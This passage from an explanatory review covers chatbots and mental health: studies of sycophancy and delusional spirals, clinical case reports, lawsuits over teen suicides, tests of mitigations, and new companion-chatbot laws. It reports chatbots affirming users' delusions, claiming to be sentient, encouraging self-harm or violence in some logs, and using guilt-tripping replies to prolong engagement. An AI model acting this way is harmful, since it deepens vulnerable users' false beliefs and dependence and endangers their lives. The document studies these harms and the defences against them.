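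Nor do these figures show that ChatGPT made anyone ill. Any service with 800 million users will have many who are psychotic or suicidal.

Anthropic's researchers looked for conversations in which users might hand over their beliefs, values or decisions to Claude. In the study of 1.5 million conversations that also found people regretting messages Claude had drafted, Sharma and colleagues rated three kinds of risk from "none" to "severe":

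- **Distorted beliefs.** In a severe case, Claude confirms a user's delusion, such as a government plot against them.
- **Distorted value judgements.** In a severe case, the user leaves moral judgement to Claude, as in "I only trust your ethical guidance".
- **Distorted actions.** In a severe case, the user hands over many decisions in different parts of life.

The most common severe risk was of distorted beliefs, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two types of severe risk each appeared in between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. Risk was at least moderate in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software.

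These ratings measure what a conversation could do to someone. In 0.048% of conversations, Sharma and colleagues also found signs that users had adopted a false belief and acted on it. Some of these users ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators, and most still held the belief.

The ratings are rough. Claude's ratings fell within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but there are only four levels, and two people picking levels at random would be that close 62.5% of the time. User feedback doesn't help find these cases. Conversations in which someone had adopted a false belief got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, presumably because the belief still seemed true to the user.

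### From a long conversation to a delusion

A *delusion* is a false belief that someone keeps regardless of the evidence against it. *Psychosis* is a broader loss of contact with reality, which can also include hallucinations and disorganised thinking. Journalists call delusions involving chatbots "AI psychosis", but *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, points out that this is not an established diagnosis.

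People have worked new technology into their delusions for at least a century. In 1919, a psychiatric paper described patients who believed that an "influencing machine" was controlling them. Unlike the machine those patients imagined, a chatbot replies to what a person tells it.

Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026), in *Characterizing the spiral*, propose that three chatbot habits combine into an "amplification spiral". Chatbots mirror the user's language, create content tailored to the user, and agree without checking the user's beliefs against reality. For example, a man tells a chatbot that he keeps seeing the same car and wonders if it's a signal. The chatbot adopts the word "signal", connects the car to a dispute he mentioned at work, and tells him that his instincts are sharp. The next day he reports a second car. The chatbot builds on its earlier replies, which are still in the conversation,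 and he takes its agreement as confirmation.

Lost sleep may also contribute to the spiral. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, a paper on chatbot safety, describes a minority of users who drift towards delusion or crisis over days or weeks, and lists disrupted sleep and withdrawal from other people among the less obvious harms. Someone who argues with a chatbot until four every morning may become unwell partly from exhaustion, regardless of what the chatbot says.

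*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of such conversations. It used an LLM to label 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people whose chatbot use had reportedly harmed them, many from a support group. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. The chatbots showed signs of sycophancy in more than 80% of theirs, and misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2%.

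Conversations tended to go on much longer after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest or friendship. When users disclosed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots often acknowledged their feelings, but in a few cases encouraged self-harm. The chatbots encouraged violent thoughts in a third of the cases where users disclosed them.

The LLM agreed with the researchers on labels about as well as the researchers agreed with each other (0.57 against 0.61, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A bigger problem is that Moore and colleagues had no comparison group and left out logs without signs of delusion. Chatbots might flatter people nearly as often in long conversations that end well as they did in these logs. The logs contain each part of the spiral, which makes it believable, but they can't show that the chatbots' agreement with users caused the delusions.

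Two other findings fit this idea. In most of the conversations where Sharma and colleagues found at least a moderate risk of distorted beliefs, the distortion grew as the conversation went on. *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users' Psychotic Ideations*, in Psychiatric News, reports that when researchers gave psychotic prompts to several versions of ChatGPT, every version replied inappropriately at a rate they considered unacceptable for health care.

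### Triggering an illness or making it worse

A chatbot could trigger psychosis in someone who would otherwise have stayed well, or worsen an illness that had already begun. Early psychosis could also lead someone to use a chatbot for hours. In all three cases, a doctor would see the same thing, a psychotic patient with a very long chat history.

*You're Not Crazy* describes the best-known case for chatbots as a trigger of psychosis. A 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis came to believe she could communicate with her dead brother, and her chatbot encouraged the belief. She was also short of sleep and taking prescription stimulants, both of which can contribute to psychosis. Her delusions cleared up with medication, then returned three months later, after she had stopped the medication and restarted the stimulants. She kept using chatbots intensively throughout, so it is unclear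 from the relapse which of these factors mattered.

Other reports describe chatbots making an existing illness harder to treat. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties with drug-induced mania whose chatbot supported his delusions and contradicted medical advice. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who had improved little after six weeks of medication and was spending most evenings alone with a chatbot.

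*AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (Psychiatric News, 2026) describes a study of hospital records from 215,712 people who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee between December 2022 and April 2026. The researchers judged that 28 of them (0.013%) had psychosis linked to chatbot use. In 18 of these cases, the chatbot had mainly worsened existing symptoms, and in six it was the subject of the delusion. That leaves four for the other two categories in *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, an earlier version of the study: "catalyst", where the chatbot sets off new symptoms, and "co-author".

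Of the 28 patients, 61% were in their first episode of psychosis. A first episode often builds up for months before anyone diagnoses it, so this figure doesn't show that chatbots triggered the psychosis. Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, suggests that people at this stage turn to chatbots because they are "hungry for answers" about what is happening to them. First episodes also tend to come in early adulthood, when people use chatbots more.

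Twenty-four of the 28 cases (86%) came after OpenAI released GPT-4o, a notably sycophantic model, in May 2024. The time after the release made up about 57% of the study period. GPT-4o may have contributed to the increase, but by then far more people were using chatbots, and doctors had begun to ask about them.

A Danish study searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT". Aarhus University's *New research* reports that chatbot use seemed to have harmed 38 of them. Delusions were the most common problem, affecting 11 patients, or 0.02% of everyone in the study. That is close to Vanderbilt's 0.013%, and both figures are probably too low because they count only cases that clinicians wrote down. The Danish notes also described 32 patients who used chatbots in ways that might help, such as for company or to understand their symptoms.

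The clinical evidence that AI can worsen existing mental illness is much stronger than the evidence that it can trigger new illness, though neither is proven. Worsening can still be serious if it delays treatment or leads someone to stop taking medication.

Dated chat logs could help settle the order of events. UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* describes a joint study with Stanford of what one of its psychiatrists calls a "chicken and egg" problem. But a log starts only when someone begins using a chatbot, so researchers would also need to ask families when they first noticed a change.

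### The lawsuits over deaths

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* reports the family's allegation that ChatGPT guided him to take his own life.

In a court filing in November 2025, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused his death. It argued that he had misused the product, that he had been at risk for years beforehand, and that ChatGPT had told him more than 100 times to seek help. Both accounts could be partly true, since a chatbot can recommend a helpline many times and still give dangerous replies in between. *Helping people when they need it most* acknowledged that OpenAI's systems had sometimes failed to behave as intended in sensitive situations, and listed long conversations among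 the areas that needed improvement.

Two legal groups filed seven more lawsuits against OpenAI in November 2025, alleging harms that included dependency, delusions and suicide. By late February 2026, a court had combined a number of these cases into one proceeding in California, and the plaintiffs' lawyers planned to file more. OpenAI asked people to reserve judgement, because first filings often leave out relevant circumstances.

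The best-known case against Character.AI concerns Sewell Setzer III, who died by suicide in February 2024, aged 14. His mother sued the company that October, alleging that he had become dependent on its chatbots and that it had failed to protect him. Character.AI argued that its chatbots' words were protected speech, but in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss the case on that ground. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google, which was also a defendant, agreed in principle to settle with his mother and several other families. Character.AI had already announced that it would end open-ended role-play for under-18s.

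A settlement doesn't show whether a chatbot caused a death, because companies settle for many reasons, including to avoid legal costs and bad publicity. A jury's verdict would be better evidence, but juries decide whether a company is legally responsible, which is a different question from whether the person would otherwise have lived.

The cases may still help researchers. Conversations with chatbots are usually private, so a team at Carnegie Mellon University is studying court documents to see how relationships with chatbots turn harmful (Lindahl, 2026, *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship*). But these documents describe only conversations that ended badly, so a warning sign found in all of them could be just as common in conversations that did no harm.

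### Adolescents, patients and isolated people

Researchers know much more about how many adolescents use chatbots than about what happens to them afterwards. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) cites a survey of almost 11,000 people aged 13 to 17, 25% of whom had used chatbots for mental health support. Knox and colleagues cite an estimate that 52% of American teenagers use AI companions at least a few times a month. They also report that Meta's internal rules for its chatbots once allowed "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. The main trials of chatbots recruited adults, so the small average effects they found may not apply to adolescents.

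Aquilina describes a 13-year-old whose parents brought her to hospital with delusions of grandeur after a week of cold symptoms and total insomnia. When they confiscated her phone, they found thousands of messages to a chatbot, going back three months. The chatbot's replies included a false claim that someone she had a crush on felt the same way, and suggested that she had supernatural powers. She also had a mild fever and bouts of confusion, which can point to a physical illness, so the chatbot may have shaped her delusions without causing them. The case still shows that such conversations can continue for months before a parent notices.

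Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the Danish study, has given the strongest warning about chatbot use by people with mental illness. He told Aarhus University that enough is known to call chatbots risky for people with severe conditions such as schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. His caution seems sensible, though nobody knows how large the risk is. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* notes that estimates of how many patients use chatbots this way are largely missing, so the 38 Danish cases could come from a few hundred users or many thousands.

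People with few social ties may have nobody who questions what a chatbot tells them. Andreia Sofia Teixeira, a researcher at Northeastern University London, worries about an "echo chamber of one", in which a chatbot keeps reflecting a person's views and moods back at them (Northeastern University's *AI-human relationships are real and come with real consequences, researchers find*). In the ChatGPT trial, Phang and colleagues found that participants who were lonelier at the start tended to have more emotional conversations.

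Most people who rely heavily on a chatbot still have some support from other people, with gaps that the chatbot fills. Sharma and colleagues estimated that this support had collapsed in about 25% of conversations with moderate or severe reliance. A worried friend might therefore be able to step in more often than the reports of extreme isolation suggest, if the user tells them what is happening.

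### A therapy chatbot that helped

The best evidence that an LLM can help people with a mental illness comes from a 2025 trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot built at Dartmouth College. The trial randomly assigned 210 American adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to use Therabot for four weeks or to join a waiting list. Symptoms improved significantly more among Therabot users, which Moore and colleagues cite as a sign of potential benefit.

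People on a waiting list know they are getting no treatment, and they may put off seeking other help. The trial therefore shows that Therabot was better than waiting, but not whether it was better than a human therapist, a self-help book or an equally friendly chatbot with no training in therapy. Østergaard was unimpressed by the trials of therapy chatbots so far and wants future ones to be as rigorous as trials of other treatments.

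The result also doesn't apply to ChatGPT or Replika. Therabot's developers trained it on therapy dialogues written for the purpose, and staff monitored the trial conversations so they could step in. Nobody monitors conversations this way when a person confides in a general-purpose assistant. Moore and colleagues cite an earlier test in which LLMs sometimes encouraged delusional thinking when people used them as therapists.

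Even among therapy chatbots, results for one don't reliably apply to another. *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions* distinguishes chatbots that follow a decision tree from those that use AI. A chatbot that can only choose among replies its developers wrote can't improvise support for a conspiracy theory, but it also can't respond to an unusual problem. An average across both kinds is therefore weak evidence about the safety of either.

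Therabot's trial was also far too small to rule out rare harm. About 100 people used the chatbot at first. Even if none of them had come to serious harm, the true rate could have been as high as 3%.

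## Measures against misplaced reliance and how well they work

Staff monitored Therabot's trial conversations so they could step in, but no company has enough staff to do that for everyone who confides in a chatbot. Other measures make people check an AI's answers, change how the AI replies, limit how people use it, or put legal duties on companies. Researchers know most about the measures that make people check answers, because they can test them using questions with right answers and count the mistakes.

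### Making people think first

A *cognitive forcing function* is a feature that makes people think before they can accept an AI's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three of them in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), in which 199 people chose healthier ingredients for meals with an AI's help. One feature required people to give their own answer before they saw the AI's, another made them wait for the AI's answer, and the third showed it only if they asked. Overall, people relied less on the AI's wrong answers with these features than when its answer and an explanation appeared immediately.

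But people gave the worst ratings to the features that reduced overreliance most, so a company that wants satisfied users has little reason to add them. The features also did more for people who enjoy effortful thinking. Shaw and Nave found that such people were already more accurate with a faulty assistant, so the people who most need cognitive forcing may benefit least from it.

In Shaw and Nave's experiments, paying people for correct answers and giving them immediate feedback roughly doubled the share of faulty AI answers they rejected. These conditions are hard to reproduce at home, where nobody pays people to be right and feedback on a medical question may come months later, if at all.

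Making people more sceptical can also lower their accuracy, because they will reject some right answers too. Let *p* be the share of questions the AI gets right and *h* the chance that a person would get a question right alone. If a feature cuts acceptance of wrong answers by *w* and of right answers by *r*, and people who reject an answer use their own, then

change in accuracy = (1 − *p*) × *w* × *h* − *p* × *r* × (1 − *h*)

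Suppose *w* is 20 percentage points, *r* is 5, and people are right half the time on their own. The feature then raises accuracy by 2.5 points if the AI is right 60% of the time, makes no difference at 80%, and lowers accuracy by about 2 points at 95%. Current chatbots get most everyday factual questions right, so a forced pause before every answer would probably do more harm than good. A pause makes more sense before a rare, high-stakes decision, such as stopping a medication.

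People may do better to check an AI's plan before it starts a long task. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) applies this idea to AI-assisted writing, where a bad assumption is easier to fix in a plan than in a finished draft.

### Explanations and expressions of doubt

Explaining an AI's answers does not necessarily help people catch its mistakes. Bansal, Wu and colleagues tested this in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), using review classification and law school admission questions. People did better with the AI's help, but adding explanations did not improve their performance further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

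Explanations help people catch an AI's mistakes only if explanations of wrong answers are less convincing than explanations of right ones. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time, and gives a convincing explanation for 95% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones. Someone who reads a convincing explanation should raise their confidence in the answer only from 80% to about 81%. People who raise it further will accept more wrong answers. LLMs make this problem worse, because they can write a fluent case for almost anything.

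*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 308 people in which explanations from LLMs increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the response included sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. Sources give people something to check outside the AI's own text, though checking takes time.

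An AI can also reduce misplaced reliance by expressing uncertainty. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the AI began its answers with first-person phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less and got more questions right. The impersonal "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance. Such phrases are useful only if they accompany wrong answers more often than right ones, and people will learn to ignore them if they appear in every answer.

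### Changing how the AI replies

These methods are hard to apply to a quarrel, because there is no agreed answer to check the AI's judgement against. Asking for the user's own verdict first might even backfire. If a woman typed that her sister had overreacted, an agreeable AI would confirm it.

A more direct remedy is to train the AI to agree less. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward for agreeing replies, just large enough to stop training from making agreement more common. In their model, this works out as

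penalty = (1/*β*) × ln(average *e*^(*βr*) of agreeing replies / average *e*^(*βr*) of other replies)

where *r* is a reply's reward and *β* is how hard training pushes towards high rewards. If every agreeing reply scores *d* points more than every other reply, the penalty is simply *d*. However, a model that agreed too much before this training would still do so afterwards. In a quarrel, where nobody knows who was at fault, the penalty would also discourage agreement that the user deserved.

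Anthropic found that its newer model was less sycophantic, but it measured Claude's replies, not what users did afterwards. Removing flattery may not be enough to change users' behavior, because the clear effect on people's willingness to make amends came from comparing an affirming AI with a disapproving one, not a neutral one. An AI may have to challenge people before they change their minds, and many people prefer an AI that doesn't challenge them.

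Warning people about sycophancy would be cheaper than retraining a model. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues tested warning labels with 2,610 people and found that the labels changed how people saw the AI but not how much it influenced them.

An AI could also ask about the other person's side without giving a verdict. Cheng and colleagues suggest that affirming replies may discourage repair by narrowing people's focus to themselves. But the comparison replies in their experiments also disapproved of the user, so it is unclear whether a question like "How do you think your sister saw it?" would work alone. Adding a third group that got only the question would test this.

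The best evidence that a design change affects attachment comes from the month-long UK trial. Kirk and colleagues found that people were less sad to lose a relationship-avoiding chatbot than a relationship-seeking one, and rated it just as helpful. But the relationship-avoiding chatbot did not improve their psychosocial health, so the case for it depends on whether attachment does harm that a four-week trial can't detect.

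#### Pointing people towards other people

Shi and colleagues want chatbots to prompt users periodically to share their concerns with a friend, a relative or a mental health professional. *INTIMA* (2025), a test of how models behave when users treat them as companions, checks whether models make this kind of suggestion and whether they present themselves as better than human company. It does not measure whether users follow the suggestion.

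Human contact may help people who do follow the suggestion to seek it. UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) reports that, among users who had become emotionally attached to chatbots, building real-world relationships reduced dependence the most. This finding relies on users' own accounts, and people who manage to build relationships may have been less dependent to begin with. Repeating the suggestion also doesn't guarantee that it will work, since OpenAI says ChatGPT told Adam Raine more than 100 times to seek help.

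In Dunn's experiment on difficult conversations, people who used AI to prepare for one were more likely to have it. A practical offer such as "Shall we work out what to say to her?" may therefore be more effective than "Have you considered talking to someone?", though the experiment did not compare the two.

AI companions could also be designed to be easier to leave. Knox and colleagues point to the Tamagotchi, a digital pet from the 1990s. Neglected pets died, which upset children, but some that were well cared for grew up, found a partner and moved away. Users might feel less guilty about leaving an AI companion if its story also ended happily, although this is still only a suggestion.

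### Reminders that the chatbot isn't human

Laws that require AI notices are based on the assumption that people are less likely to become attached to a chatbot if they remember it's a machine. Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo dispute this in an opinion paper. According to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, they cite multiple studies in which people became strongly attached to companions they knew weren't human.

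Some researchers argue that reminding users that a chatbot isn't human may strengthen their attachment to it. Many people confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and so won't judge them or gossip about them, and confiding makes people feel closer. Reminders could also distress someone who has no other company. The researchers worry most that a suicidal person could take the reminder to mean that they must leave this world to join the chatbot, a wish that one young person expressed in a final message.

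This argument is plausible but hasn't been tested directly. Experiments on labels show that people feel less heard when they think a reply came from an AI, so a reminder may well take away some comfort. But those experiments compared people who thought a reply came from an AI with people who thought it came from a human, and a notice doesn't change what someone who has used Replika for a year believes about the source of its replies. One final message also can't show how often reminders cause harm.

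Karen Shen, a researcher at the University of British Columbia, thinks that reminders in the chat could help, because "some users don't know that AI chatbots are not real". She and the critics may be thinking of different users. A notice at the start of a chat informs a confused person and does little harm, while one that interrupts a conversation about a bereavement is more likely to hurt. Michigan State University (2026) reports that Laestadius and Campos-Castillo want researchers to find the best wording. Companies could test wording and timing by randomly assigning users to different versions.

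Reminders on the usual schedule may make little difference either way. New York requires one every three hours during continuing use, and California requires the same for known minors. In the survey of adult Character.AI users, the typical person used chatbots for about half an hour a day and so would rarely see a reminder. The heaviest users, who may be the most isolated, would see them.

### Limits on memory

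Shi and colleagues propose limiting what a chatbot remembers from one emotionally supportive conversation to the next. They argue that memory makes a chatbot feel familiar and speeds up attachment.

The UK trial offers little support for this. Memory made little difference, and friendliness did about five times as much as memory to make the chatbot seem like a friend. A regulator who wanted to reduce attachment would therefore do better to limit a chatbot's claims to have feelings than its memory of past conversations.

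Four weeks of short chats may be too little for memory to matter, so the trial doesn't rule out an effect after a year. But by then users would also lose more from a cap. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) examined teenagers' accounts on Reddit and found distress after changes to a companion's memory or availability. It recommends letting users inspect, correct, delete, transfer or reset what the companion has stored. These controls would suit both users who want to keep their history and those who regret it, though someone dependent on a companion may never choose to reset it.

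Preventing delusions may be a better reason to limit a chatbot's memory. A chatbot that brings up the "signal" a user reported from a passing car yesterday can strengthen a false belief, whether or not the user feels attached to the chatbot. But a chatbot with no memory can't detect that someone has become more hopeless over three weeks. Limiting its ability to return to particular topics would keep more of this benefit than a general cap on memory.

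### What the laws require

California's first companion chatbot law, *Senate Bill No. 243* (California Legislature, 2025), took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires a notice that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person might think it was human. Every operator must also have a protocol for suicidal users, which includes referring them to a crisis service. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many of these referrals they made, but the counts will not show whether users contacted the service.

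On 10 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed a much stricter law for children, SB 1119, known as Adam's Law. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) replaces SB 243's rules for minors:

| Subject | SB 243 | Adam's Law, mostly from July 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Who counts as a minor | Users the operator knows are under 18 | The operator must determine every user's age or protect everyone |
| Time | A break reminder at least every three hours | One hour per session and two hours a day |
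| Memory between conversations | No limit | Off by default, with exceptions for ages 16 and 17 |
| Emotional bond | No specific rule | Reasonable measures against romance, excessive flattery, claims of feelings and encouraging emotional reliance |
| Penalties | Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation | Prosecutors can seek up to $15,000 per affected child; harmed children can sue for damages |

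Only a parent using a linked account can change the time and memory settings. The law also requires companies to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from claiming a special understanding of the child. In testimony that Shi and colleagues quote, the Raine family said ChatGPT made such a claim when it told their son that it knew him better than his brother did.

Some details may weaken the law. It bars chatbots from discouraging breaks, which should rule out "You're leaving already?" but may not rule out "before you go, I want to say one more thing", the reply that kept people talking longest in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment. The law also seems to leave a gap in protection for minors, because it deletes SB 243's rules for them from January 2027, six months before most of the replacements begin. Independent audits start by 2029, but companies with under $500 million in annual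 revenue, which would include the makers of many companion apps, are exempt until 2032.

Other states have followed. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) counts twelve state laws by September 2026. Those in New York, California and Hawaii were in force by then, and the other nine take effect in 2027. All twelve require AI notices and a protocol for suicidal users, and ten add protections for minors. Oregon goes further than most by requiring companies to draw on clinical expertise when a user remains suicidal after getting a referral.

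### Whether ChatGPT counts as a companion

Most people who seek company or support from AI use a general-purpose assistant, so these laws will miss much of the behaviour they target if they cover only companion apps. California's SB 243 defines a companion chatbot as one that can meet social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) concludes that this definition probably covers some general-purpose chatbots. SB 243 exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity, but people use ChatGPT for more than that. Shi and colleagues still want the law to include general-purpose chatbots unambiguously.

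The laws of Colorado, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska are broader. *Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that they cover any public AI service that mainly simulates human conversation, whether or not its makers designed it for relationships. By contrast, *The Chatbot Moment* (Future of Privacy Forum) describes a proposed federal law, the GUARD Act, whose coverage depends on whether a system's makers designed or marketed it for companionship. Under that test, a company could avoid the rules by advertising its product as a coding assistant, even if it also acts like a companion.

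McQue (2026), in *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country*, reports that technology companies are trying to write safety rules with definitions that exempt some of their main products. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* found that several state bills exclude web applications, which could exempt Google and Meta. Under some of these bills, only the state's attorney general could enforce the law, so an injured user could not sue.

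### Enforcement by December 2026

No case under SB 243 was widely known by early December, eleven months after the law took effect. States have instead relied mostly on older consumer protection laws. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) describes Kentucky's suit against Character.AI as the first by a state over an AI chatbot.

On 14 October, eight more states sued OpenAI in separate but coordinated cases. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*, they allege that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while rushing safety testing and allowing harm to minors. Arizona also accuses the company of hiding its use of human-like design and sycophancy to make users dependent. The same day, the Federal Trade Commission reportedly demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about their safeguards and marketing.

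Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska are among the eight, and their chatbot laws don't take effect until 2027. Under consumer protection law, a state also doesn't have to prove that ChatGPT is a companion. But it does have to show that the company misled people or treated them unfairly, which is harder than showing that the company left out a required notice.

Mills (2026) reports in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* that Italy fined Replika €5 million under data protection law. Companies have also changed their products under pressure, but the Illinois Attorney General warns in *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) that Character.AI's limits on minors are voluntary and that a new owner could reverse them.

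### Regulating by how people use AI

Shi and colleagues argue that the law should regulate an AI according to how people use it, not what its maker calls it. In the 28-day trial they cite, discussing personal topics with ChatGPT, which had no companion features, somewhat shifted people's preferences from confiding in humans towards confiding in AI. Besides the memory cap and the prompts to talk to other people, Shi and colleagues want chatbots to tell users when a conversation has moved from a task to emotional support. They also want companies to stop rewarding emotional conversations for keeping people engaged, and to publish independent audits of whether heavy users have less human contact.

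To notify users of a shift, software must scan every conversation for signs of emotion, and it will often be wrong. Suppose 3% of conversations involve emotional support, and a detector catches 90% of these but also flags 5% of the rest. Out of 1,000 conversations, it would correctly flag 27 and wrongly flag about 49. Most notices would go to people who weren't seeking emotional support, and users would soon ignore them. The proposal about engagement avoids this problem because a company can leave a whole class of rewards out of training without telling users what their conversations are about.

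Age checks raise a different privacy problem. California will rely mainly on an age bracket that a phone's operating system passes to the app, which reveals fairly little. For websites, Eichen and Leong explain that the state's proposed rules allow face scans, government identification or cryptographic proof of age, but don't allow companies to simply ask users their age. An adult who wants to discuss a divorce anonymously may therefore have to give a company a photograph of their face.

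Adults also have some claim to decide for themselves whether to use AI companions. ITIF's *AI companions risk over regulation with state legislation* (2025) objects that many bills consider only the risks of companions and overlook their benefits for adults. Newsom made a similar point about teenagers when he vetoed AB 1064, an earlier bill on children's use of chatbots. His veto message, which a California Legislature analysis quotes, warned that the bill's restrictions could unintentionally ban minors from using tools they need to learn to use safely.

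Rules meant to protect teenagers can also discourage them from asking for help. Under Adam's Law, a company may alert a linked parent if a child seems about to attempt suicide, and must tell the child in advance that this can happen. An alert could save a life, but a teenager who fears their parents' reaction may not tell the chatbot anything. The law partly addresses this problem by letting companies connect the child directly to a crisis line instead, and by prohibiting alerts that would put the child in serious danger.

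These objections are much stronger against some duties than others. A crisis protocol or a ban on guilt-tripping people who say goodbye barely affects ordinary adults, so there is a good case for applying both to every chatbot that people confide in. Time limits and memory caps take away something that many adults value, and there is little evidence that they help. In California, a company that doesn't check ages will have to apply the children's limits to everyone. Adults would then have to prove their age before a companion could remember personal details, such as a late husband's name.
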